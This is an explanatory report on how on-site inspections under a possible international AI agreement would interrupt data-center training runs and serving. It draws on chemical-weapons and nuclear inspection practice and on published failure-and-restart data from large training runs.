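# How inspections would disrupt AI training runs and data-center uptime

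## AI data centers, training runs and proposals to inspect them

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized computers on which companies train AI models and run them for customers. Under several proposals for an international agreement on AI, inspectors would visit these sites, as inspectors already visit chemical plants and nuclear facilities under arms-control treaties. At one of the largest sites, they may find tens of thousands of chips working on a single computation that began weeks earlier. What has to stop during an inspection depends mostly on what the chips are doing that day and how close to them the inspectors need to get.

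### Chips, clusters and networks

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and analysts often count them in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia GPU. A server is one computer, commonly with eight accelerators inside. Operators stack servers in racks, steel cabinets about as tall as a person. In some newer designs, a rack's 72 accelerators work together so closely that the rack behaves like one machine, and opening one part may require stopping the whole rack. A cluster is a set of racks on one fast network. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight treaty proposals, equates 10 megawatts of power with about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

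A cluster has an internal network, which carries intermediate results between chips, and a link to the outside world, which carries incoming data, customers' requests and the model's answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats the outside link as the natural place for network taps, devices that copy traffic for separate analysis. Technicians can hardly touch the internal cabling without disturbing the job running over it. A fault on the outside link may cut off every customer but leave a training run unharmed if its data is already on site.

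### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting days to months on thousands of chips, that produces or improves a model. Regulators usually measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. He wrote that the most capable models of that time took months to train and used a large fraction of a company's computing power throughout. An inspector who visits a leading developer's biggest site is therefore quite likely to arrive during a run.

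In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large set of examples. At each training step, every chip does its share of the computation, and all the chips exchange results before the next step begins. In a run on 32,000 chips in 4,000 servers, switching off one server without warning usually leaves the other 3,999 idle until the operator swaps in a spare and restarts the job.

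The operator can restart an interrupted run because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's full state (the model's parameters, the training algorithm's running totals and the position in the data). Hardware in a large cluster fails often enough that no developer would attempt a long run without checkpoints, and operators can use them to resume after an inspection too. If inspectors give enough notice for the operator to save a checkpoint before a planned stop, the run loses only the time spent stopped and restarting. An unplanned stop also loses the work done since the last checkpoint.

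Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. Part of the cluster generates attempts and part adjusts the model. Adjusting the model resembles pretraining and is about as easily disrupted. Generating attempts is less easily disrupted, since in many set-ups losing a server means losing only the attempts in progress on it.

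Serving, or inference, means running a finished model for its users. One copy of the model fits on a server or a handful of them, and a site may run thousands of copies. An operator can drain a server by sending it no new requests and letting the current ones finish, then hand it to a technician while the rest of the cluster keeps running. Losing any one machine therefore disrupts serving far less than it disrupts pretraining. Losing a whole site disrupts serving more, because customers notice at once and may have contracts that promise availability, while only the developer is waiting hour by hour on a paused training run.

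### Whom an inspection interrupts

Up to three companies can be involved in operating the same rack. The developer designs the model, starts the run and controls the checkpoints. The cloud provider owns the machines and assigns work to them. The landlord owns the building and is responsible for physical access, power and cooling. Google can fill all three roles, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from others.

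This division affects what each company can agree to. A landlord can let inspectors into the hall but has no right to open a tenant's servers, and a cloud provider can drain a server but may not know which training run its customer has under way. Contracts therefore have to set out what each party will do. Lawyers already give such advice about export law. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) recommends that companies hosting GPU servers use their contract terms to prepare for changes in US rules. A duty to admit inspectors would call for similar clauses, which would also need to settle who pays when an inspection stops a training run by a customer that has no direct contract with the landlord.

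### What inspectors would verify, and how

An agreement might limit the number and location of a country's chips, cap the size of training runs, or ban certain runs. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. The last is the hardest. The research group Epoch AI, whose counts they cite, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located facilities housing only 15 percent of them, having looked only for large facilities. The search for undeclared chips relies mostly on satellite images, building permits and informants, which don't interrupt operations, so the disruption falls on operators who declared their sites and let inspectors in.

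The work at a declared site comes in three kinds.

| Inspection work | Typical tasks | What may have to stop | Who feels it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | Walking the halls, counting racks and chips against a declared list, interviewing staff | Often nothing; maintenance and deliveries may have to wait | Landlord and cloud provider |
| Equipment checks | Reading serial numbers, opening servers, testing chips or taking samples away | The servers or racks under examination, and any run that depends on them | Cloud provider, and the developer if a run is under way |
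| Monitoring | Cameras, power sensors, network taps, software reports from the chips, re-running samples of work | Some machines or links during installation; a little capacity afterwards | Cloud provider at first, then the developer, whose activity becomes visible |

A routine inspection is a scheduled check of a declared site and implies no suspicion. A challenge inspection is one that a state requests at short notice because it suspects another state of a violation. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven provide for on-site inspectors, six for challenge inspections and five for tamper-proof cameras. Only three include recomputation, in which the verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match.

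Few dispute that inspections are feasible, though counting chips is much easier than proving what they computed in the past. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if states grant them access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and monitoring that can catch active deception. The scheme's developers consider that level out of reach for now.

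*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers a narrower task, confirming that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. It rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as relatively invasive, but only during set-up. Its more unusual idea is the random return request, which requires an owner to send back particular chips at short notice. This would avoid a site visit, but the owner would have to remove working chips from servers.

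The arrangement that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient is much more extensive than any of these checks alone. Every chip sits in a monitored facility, and inspectors initially have ongoing physical access. Cameras, power and network measurements, security functions on the chips and recomputation checks then cover what the machines do. If doubt remains, the operator switches the chips off and the inspectors verify that they stay off. As a last resort, the whole facility closes. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not commercial friction, so it does not estimate what the operator would lose. Koopmanschap and Barten do argue that reliable monitoring lets permitted work continue, which makes governments more willing to sign. On that view, accepting an afternoon's outage to install a sensor helps an operator avoid a shutdown.

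How much training inspections could disrupt depends on the treaty. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two designs. Inference-only verification confirms that the monitored chips only serve permitted models, which suits a general pause on training. Training verification checks that runs stay within agreed limits, such as a ceiling on FLOP. It is technically harder but allows some training to continue. The treaty itself stops training runs under a pause, so any further disruption from inspectors falls on serving. Under a ceiling, inspectors have to work around live runs, and they as well as the developer have to deal with the fragility of pretraining. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation and not a forecast, has the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its verification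 plan, as Lui describes it, starts with inference-only checks and moves on to verified training.

### Where things stand in December 2026

A search of the news from October to early December 2026 found no agreement that provides for on-site inspection of AI data centers.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On November 20, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but nobody has announced what these would contain or when negotiations would start, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on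 human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appeared in no written statement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how it would work. Officials also discussed a channel in September for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet in operation in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

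The accord in that headline, which ten countries including the United Kingdom, Japan and India have signed, aims to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling, and attacks on ports, energy and computer networks. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that on November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. It would be hard to persuade him to accept inspectors from an international body, even if inspections didn't reduce uptime.

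In the United States, the closest thing to inspection is a voluntary audit. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls on frontier models, a team to test the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the reports. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it is not legally binding, sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not specify what an auditor must test. At a December 3 meeting, the companies promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 and to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

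Outside evaluators mostly examine models, and no law requires companies to admit them. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the nonprofit SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although the field's own standard is that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations whose staff will work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of what they may see, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Testing a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model, uses some computing power, but the training run that produced the copy can continue.

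On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a set of principles for AI legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists among his proposals mandatory risk assessments before training, embedded evaluators, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Because the run had not started, the delay interrupted no computation, but it was much longer than an outage of a few hours. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

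Export control efforts are laying some groundwork for checking hardware as a by-product. A House committee has passed a bill that would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and the Senate's defense bill includes a companion version. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures jointly.

The monitoring equipment is still at the design and prototype stage. One example is the sensor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which distinguishes training from permitted work by the electric current a GPU draws. In the LessWrong post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that governments agreeing to a training pause now would have to close data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites, because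 the technical tools are not ready, and that better tools would let the sites reopen. He says he is not an expert and used AI heavily in his research, but Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme also falls back on keeping chips off when nobody can verify them.

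## How chemical and nuclear inspections limit disruption to working plants

International inspectors have visited working chemical plants since 1997, under rules meant to keep those plants running. The rules come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires member states to open part of their civilian chemical industry to inspection. The treaty covers civilian plants because some ordinary commercial chemicals are also ingredients of poison gas. A plant in Baltimore once made thiodiglycol, which is one chemical step from mustard agent. AI chips pose a similar problem because they can do both permitted and forbidden work and mostly belong to private companies.

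The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. How they treat a plant depends on which chemicals it handles. Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, which have little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. A fourth category covers plants that make none of these chemicals but produce enough other organic chemicals that they could conceivably switch to making them.

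### Notice, duration and frequency

| Type of plant | Minimum notice | Maximum length of inspection | Maximum frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country (72 for a first inspection) | No general limit; the facility agreement may set one | No general limit; depends on risk |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours | Two a year per site |
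| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Two a year per site, within a national cap |
| Other organic chemical plants | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Two a year per site, within the same cap |

The figures for Schedules 2 and 3 match the treaty's Verification Annex, as published by the OPCW. The part of the Annex that governs Schedule 1 sites sets no notice period in hours, and bases the length and timing of inspections on the risk that the site poses. The 24- and 72-hour notice periods come from the US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015). They end when the team arrives at the airport, and the host government then has up to 12 hours to get the inspectors to the site, so plant managers given 24 hours' notice have somewhat more than a day.

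The annual cap on inspections of a country's Schedule 3 and other plants is three plus 5 percent of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. The cap is eight inspections for a country with 100 declared sites and reaches 20 at 340 sites.

Inspectors visit most plants far less often than the limits allow. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms, puts the average interval between inspections at two to three years for Schedule 1 sites and three to four years for Schedule 2 sites. A Schedule 2 plant that stopped completely for 96 hours every three or four years would lose about 0.3 percent of its operating time, and plants rarely have to stop.

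The treaty's heaviest inspections, the open-ended ones at Schedule 1 sites, take place where there is no large commercial process to interrupt. A country may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and its total stock may never exceed one tonne. Its main production site may use reaction vessels of at most 100 litres, on lines that are not set up for continuous operation. An AI agreement couldn't limit disruption in this way, because the data centers of most interest to inspectors would also be the ones running the largest continuous computations.

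A challenge inspection can cover any site in a member state, declared or not. The team gives 12 hours' notice before entering the country and may stay for 84 hours, working around the clock. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK government, although Britain and other states have held practice exercises.

### From the notice to the report

An inspection begins with a message from the OPCW to the national government, which has one hour to acknowledge it. The message names the site, the inspectors and their time of arrival. British officials then telephone the company and start helping it prepare. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asks the company whether it consents, and seeks an administrative warrant if it refuses, according to the current edition of the bureau's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*.

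At the airport, officials check the inspectors' passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. A British site can usually expect two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take samples, escorted by two officials and a technical adviser. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study of the treaty's implications for American industry by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, predicted larger teams of six to ten inspectors before the treaty took effect.

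Company staff first brief the inspectors on the site, its products and its safety rules. The treaty allows up to three hours for this, but the UK government finds that one hour is usually enough and that a thorough briefing can shorten the rest of the visit. The inspectors also need a lockable room, which they seal whenever they leave.

The inspectors often tour the site next, sometimes by car. They then propose a plan and discuss it with the company and its government escorts. They can change the order of the visit if a plant manager is available only on certain days, or split into two groups on a large site. They have the right to ask to work through the night, but in Britain they keep to the plant's normal hours as far as possible.

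In the physical inspection, inspectors follow the chemicals from the tanks where ingredients arrive, along the feed lines to the reactors, and on to storage and waste treatment. The Annex includes the "external aspect" of reaction vessels among the things to examine, so inspectors can do much of this work without anyone opening a reactor. They also look for signs of illicit production, such as decontamination equipment, unusual security or blast protection. Many legitimate plants have some of these, and company staff explain why.

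Inspectors next compare the company's records with its declaration. At Schedule 2 plants they ask for a material balance, an account of every quantity of the chemical that entered, left or stayed on the site, for the past three years and the current year to date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* gives this formula for a plant that makes such a chemical:

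opening inventory + amount produced = transfers out + closing inventory

If a plant starts the year with 5 tonnes, makes 40 and ships 38, it should have 7 left. Inspectors then check the totals against a sample of batch records. Small gaps are normal because some material is wasted or left in drums, but the company has to explain them. At Schedule 3 and other plants, inspectors only spot-check production logs, maintenance records and utility reports. If a clerk has prepared the files, most of this work can happen in an office while the plant runs.

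Inspectors may also request samples to check for undeclared chemicals. Plant staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the company can keep duplicates. The treaty calls for on-site analysis where possible. If samples must leave the site, at least two approved laboratories analyze them.

At the end, the inspectors give the company and its government their preliminary findings in writing, and the two sides meet to resolve any ambiguities within 24 hours. A final report follows within ten days. Including the briefing and closing discussions, a 24-hour inspection can occupy some of the plant's staff for about 51 hours, but the production line need not stop during that time.

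### The rule against hampering a plant

Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires inspectors to avoid "unnecessarily hampering or delaying the operation of a facility" and forbids them to operate any facility themselves. To see an idle machine run, for example, they have to ask the plant's representative, who must comply "to the extent possible".

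The word "unnecessarily" allows for necessary delays, and the same Annex gives inspectors unimpeded access to the site and lets them choose what to examine. However, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that plant officials could refuse an unreasonable request because of safety or undue disruption if they found another way to satisfy the inspectors that the plant was complying. They might offer more records, or a walk through another area after covering sensitive equipment. A flat refusal would be risky because it could look like an attempt to hide something, and the final report must describe how far the host state cooperated.

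Many of these arguments can take place before a routine inspection, when the government and the OPCW negotiate the facility agreement. Schedule 2 plants must have one within 90 days of the first inspection unless the OPCW and the government agree that it is unnecessary. Schedule 3 plants get one only on request. The agreement can fix which areas inspectors will visit, where they may take samples and which records they may read. In the United States, the company can help prepare for the negotiations, observe them and comment on the draft.

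The Office of Technology Assessment described how an inspection agreement might protect a secret catalyst. Taking a sample midway through the process would reveal the catalyst, and sampling at some points could also disrupt production. The agreement could rule out sampling at those points and let inspectors test the ingredients and the finished product instead. So that these limits didn't make cheating easy, it could also let inspectors sample undeclared vessels at random wherever a company might divert chemicals.

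### What trial inspections cost

Before the treaty took effect, countries held more than 200 trial inspections at their own sites. The first American trial took place in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia. The plant made a compound with commercial uses that a weapons program could convert into nerve agents. The company told the government that preparing for the trial took 100 staff hours and cost $10,000, including the use of its own analytical equipment.

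The Pentagon estimated a far higher cost of $200,000 to $500,000 per site for the most difficult cases, such as large sites with many relevant areas, or defense plants making secret materials for stealth aircraft. Most of the money would pay for staff time to train escorts, cover equipment and hold mock inspections. Akzo's figure was the reported cost of preparing one commercial plant for a friendly rehearsal, so the two estimates don't really conflict.

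Industry representatives doubted the $10,000 estimate because a real inspection would involve foreign inspectors and probably different procedures. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Pentagon's range might be exaggerated because some of the costs would arise only once, the staffing estimates looked too high, and companies would get better at hosting inspections with practice.

Lost production could add to either figure. The Office thought a company might shut down part of a plant during a visit for safety or to protect trade secrets. A company might also move a process elsewhere so that inspectors examining one product didn't learn about a more valuable one beside it. The Office expected both to be rare. In each case the company would be choosing to stop, often because of what inspectors might see rather than because the inspectors needed the line stopped.

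The OPCW reimburses the host government for expenses such as the inspectors' lodging, transport and interpreters. When the Office wrote, no US fund covered companies' own preparation costs, and it expected companies to pay these themselves. US regulations now require every inspected facility to report its costs within 90 days and suggest listing any production shutdown separately. Those reports would be better evidence than any estimate from before 1997 because they record actual costs.

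### What small firms feared in 1997

At a US Senate hearing on April 15, 1997, nine days before the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, several companies described how they expected inspections to affect them. Their statements are in the Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, led the hearing, and most of the witnesses were critics, although the head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which supported ratification, also testified.

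Ralph Johnson, speaking for Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, estimated that an inspection would cost up to about $50,000 per site, based on the company's experience with environmental inspectors. He considered the likely loss of confidential information a bigger problem. Dixie made specialty chemicals in small batches, and an inspector watching a reactor could learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time. Makers of bulk chemicals had less to lose because they could buy their methods from engineering firms.

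Sterling Chemicals projected that preparing for and completing one inspection would cost at least $200,000 to $300,000, plus duplicate samples. It had cut staff and doubted that the remaining employees could handle the paperwork. Confidential information again came first on its list of concerns.

Wayne Spears, whose company made plastic pipe fittings, was delaying a half-million-square-foot factory expansion because he didn't know what the treaty would require. He didn't want inspectors to see his production methods, and said he wouldn't even let in the suppliers of his own machines.

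The refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock came closest to complaining about interrupted production. It argued that the treaty's requirement to declare certain newly planned activities five days in advance would keep it from adjusting to changes in crude oil or equipment failures. It objected to the reporting, which it expected to cost $500,000 a year at its three refineries, but didn't claim that inspectors would stop its plants.

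All of these were predictions by companies that hadn't yet hosted an inspection under the treaty, and some may have misunderstood their obligations. Senator Joseph Biden replied that the treaty exempted oil refineries and plastics makers from its routine duties, so the main possibility for Ultramar and Spears would have been a challenge inspection. The Commerce Department expected inspectors to visit about 40 commercial sites a year nationwide, and more than 90 percent of the companies required to file declarations would complete only a three-page form.

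The evidence for the worry about secrets was better. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the committee about mock inspections at two industrial chemical plants. At one, analysts could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, soil and water collected outside the buildings revealed the product and some details of the process. Such sampling would take almost no production time but could still expose a valuable company secret.

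The Office of Technology Assessment had also concluded in 1993 that industry worried mainly about trade secrets, and less about disruption because the treaty explicitly limited it. It thought companies could manage the risk to trade secrets with preparation, and that inspections might add little to the many existing means of industrial espionage.

### Nuclear plants that stop to be measured

Nuclear inspections can stop production. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needs precise accounts of uranium and plutonium to check that states don't divert them from civilian use to weapons. Its benchmark for low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, is 75 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel may process hundreds of tonnes of uranium a year, some of it as powder that collects in ducts, filters and furnaces. To measure how much uranium the plant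 holds, the operator normally has to stop the lines, clean them out and put the material into containers for staff to weigh and inspectors to check.

Operators usually stop the plant for an inventory once a year. The stop can last days or longer, depending on the plant, but the operator proposes the date and can combine the inventory with maintenance, a holiday or a switch between products. Operators also need accurate inventories for their own accounts and for national regulators, so the IAEA isn't responsible for all the lost operating time. Between inventories, its inspectors make shorter visits to check records and deliveries while the plant runs. The standard agreement between the IAEA and a state, like the chemical treaty, requires inspectors to avoid undue interference with operations.

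Inspections disrupt power reactors less than plants that handle loose material, partly because inspectors can identify and count fuel assemblies one by one instead of having to measure the material. The operator also has to shut down and open the reactor for refueling anyway, so inspectors can check the fuel during the planned outage and rely on seals and cameras in between.

### Which of these methods would work in a data center

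Inspectors could account for chips much as chemical inspectors account for a declared substance. The chips present at the last visit, plus deliveries, minus removals, should equal the chips present now. Purchase and repair records would supply most of the numbers. Because chips are separate objects, inspectors could count them without anything like cleaning out a fuel plant. Counting might still disrupt work if operators had to open servers to read the serial numbers.

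The equivalent for computation would be a balance of chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the hours spent on declared jobs, repairs and idling should add up to that total. Scheduling logs would record how the hours were used, and electricity bills would provide a rough independent check, like the utility reports inspectors already read at Schedule 3 plants. The operator could assemble these records without pausing a job.

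However, a balance of chip-hours would be weaker evidence than a chemical one. An inspector can detect a secret shipment of ten tonnes of a chemical by measuring the shortfall in the company's tanks. Mislabeling a training run as serving customers doesn't change the number of chip-hours used, and the company can send out a copy of the resulting model while keeping the original.

Sampling differs even more between chemical plants and data centers. Chemical production leaves residue that can last for weeks, which helps to explain why occasional visits are useful. The treaty also permits permanent instruments at Schedule 1 sites, but the US regulations don't anticipate their use at the facilities they cover. A chip's working memory, once overwritten, holds no comparable trace of last month's job, so inspectors would need evidence saved at the time, such as checkpoints or copies of network traffic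 from a tap. The operator can copy a checkpoint while the run continues, much as a plant worker draws a sample from a line, and the verifier can then check it by recomputation on other machines. But the arrangements for saving this evidence have to be in place before the run starts, so some of the disruption would come from installing equipment rather than from the inspection.

A data center would also lack the physical separation that helps chemical inspectors, who can often examine one production line while the next one runs and can look at a reactor from outside. Opening one server in a pretraining run may halt the rest, even if 48 hours' notice leaves ample time to save a checkpoint. A facility agreement could reduce the disruption by putting the internal network and the servers in a live run off limits until the next planned stop, and letting inspectors open spare or drained servers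 of their choice in the meantime. As with the secret catalyst, this exemption would need a safeguard against abuse, such as allowing inspectors to pick some of the running servers and seal them until the stop.

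## What a stop costs a training run

Failures stop training runs on the largest clusters several times a day, and developers have published detailed records of the time they lose. These records are a good guide to how much time a run would lose to an inspection, because it restarts in much the same way whether a chip failed or an inspector asked the operator to switch the chip off.

### Why one chip can halt thousands

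The chips in a pretraining run combine their results at the end of every step, so if one fails, the others are stuck waiting for its results. The failed chip may also have held part of the run's state that no other chip has.

The software makes it difficult to replace a chip quickly. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, mostly engineers at Meta, explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that the programs moving data between chips usually need a full list of participants at the start and can't change it later. Replacing one chip therefore means reconnecting all of them.

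A slow chip also slows the whole run, because the others wait for it at every step. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, describes two servers that operators repeatedly removed from the training job because they had become slow, although neither had failed outright. An inspection device that slowed a single server would slow the entire run in the same way.

### From the stop to the next new step

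After an unexpected failure, the operator's software first has to detect it. A crashing chip may report an error at once, but when a chip hangs, the others keep waiting until a timer runs out. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives ten minutes as the default timer in Nvidia's communication library, which allows for chips that are only slow. Better monitoring can find the faulty machine sooner. When Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. A planned stop skips this stage because the operator already knows which machines are going down.

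The scheduling software then finds replacement machines and starts the training program on them. At Meta this took up to five minutes when the job released all its chips and requested them again, and much less when the company kept spares ready. The AI developer Reflection uses only 16 of the 18 servers in each rack for its main job (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The other two do less important work until the main job needs them, so inspectors could examine them without stopping the run.

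After a planned stop, the job can usually return to the same machines if they all still work. Reflection requires repaired servers to pass a test lasting two to two and a half hours before they return to service, and an operator might well apply the same rule to servers that inspectors had opened. This caution is reasonable, given that Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of one run to seven servers whose faults corrupted the calculations, and some of the investigations took days.

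Next, the chips reconnect. With Meta's own version of the communication library, reconnecting took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Zhao and colleagues cite about 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs with standard software, so engineering quality seems to matter at least as much as cluster size.

Each chip also loads its part of the last checkpoint. At the 504-GPU cluster, loading the checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average over 20 restarts, and the storage system ran at about a fifth of its rated reading speed. The software then has to compile code and refill its data buffers during the first training step, which could take several minutes at Meta, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Meta's timings come from few experiments because repeating a test on 98,000 GPUs is very expensive.

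After an unplanned stop, the run repeats the steps it completed after the last checkpoint. The chips are fully busy during this time, but the run makes no new progress.

The interruption itself shouldn't make the model worse. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) sketches a proof that every later step follows the same rule as it would have without the pause, provided the operator restores the full state and the training schedule counts only active time. Training examples may arrive in a different order, but this doesn't bias the result. A checkpoint that saved the model's parameters but not the training algorithm's running totals would not be enough for the proof to hold.

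### Calculating the loss

If a run saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and a failure is equally likely at any moment, the failure will on average strike halfway between two checkpoints. Let *T* be the time between checkpoints, *S* the time needed to save one, *P* the pause while the machines are off, and *R* the restart. The average cost in time is then:

unplanned stop = *T*/2 + *P* + *R*

planned stop = *S* + *P* + *R*

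For most of its campaign, the job on the 504-GPU cluster saved a checkpoint about every 134 minutes. A save took around 18 seconds and a reload about 33 minutes. If inspectors stopped such a run for ten minutes, it would lose about 110 minutes without warning, or 43 minutes with enough warning to save a checkpoint. If the machines stayed off for 24 hours, it would lose 25.7 hours without warning and 24.6 hours with it.

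Notice therefore matters a great deal for short stops and very little for long ones. Doing several jobs in one stop would also save time. This run would lose over four hours to six separate ten-minute stops, even with notice, but about an hour and a half to a single one-hour stop.

Inspectors should rarely have to cause an unplanned stop. Even a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention comes with 12 hours' notice, and saving a checkpoint takes seconds or minutes. The main exception would be an accident, such as someone knocking a network cable loose.

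Operators choose *T* with failures in mind. Saving more often costs time on every save, while saving less often means repeating more work after each failure. If *M* is the mean time between failures, the share of time lost to both is approximately:

*S*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

Restarts add *R*/*M*, but that amount doesn't depend on *T*. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GoCkpt*, show, setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the best interval:

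*T* = √(2 × *S* × *M*)

If each save takes 30 seconds and failures come three hours apart, the most efficient interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 10,800), or about 805 seconds (a little over 13 minutes). At that interval, the run spends 3.7 percent of its time saving checkpoints and another 3.7 percent repeating work lost to failures. If it saved only every 30 minutes, the combined loss would rise from about 7.5 percent to 10 percent.

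The formula assumes that failures arrive at random and that training pauses during each save, but neither assumption is quite true. Reflection's software copies the training state in the background while training continues, which Reflection says adds negligible overhead, so the operator can save more often and repeat less work after a stop. As background saving improves, the practical difference between planned and unplanned stops shrinks.

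On the 504-GPU cluster, failures were about 56 hours apart. The operators saved a checkpoint every 134 minutes, but the best interval under the formula was 45 minutes. The run lost about 2.2 percent of its time at the longer interval, compared with roughly 1.3 percent at the best one. The operators came closer in a later phase, when they saved every 81.5 minutes and the best interval was 58.

### What recorded runs lost

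Large training runs already fail often. Zhang and colleagues report that the AI model OPT-175B took 33 days to train on 992 GPUs, with more than 105 restarts and no uninterrupted stretch longer than 2.8 days. The AIH Training Team's *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's figures for the largest Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours.

On the 504-GPU cluster, Lablup examined 23 runs that ended abnormally and found the last checkpoint before each one stopped. The runs lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, close to half the usual checkpoint interval, as the formula predicts. Runs that operators ended soon after a checkpoint lost only three to six minutes, while some that failed unexpectedly lost two to three hours. This is a fairly direct comparison of planned and unplanned stops, although the sample is small.

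The same study shows that a restart may not work the first time. When the system retried failed jobs automatically, only four of 12 sequences of attempts succeeded, and manual recovery succeeded even less often. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. Even if an inspection ended on time, engineers could need hours more to get the run going again.

The Beam report, published in November 2026, describes a larger and more recent run in more detail. Reflection pretrained the model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs in 21.9 days. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, nearly five times a day. The median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. Detecting the failure, shutting down and rescheduling took 5.5 minutes of that, and starting the training program took 4.2.

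The run's goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that the final result keeps, was 77.0 percent. The other 23 percent was about five days. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and the remaining 3.3 days average about 47 minutes for each of the 103 recoveries. At the median recovery time, 103 recoveries would take only about 17 hours, so most of the 3.3 days must have gone to repeated work and to recoveries that took much longer than the median.

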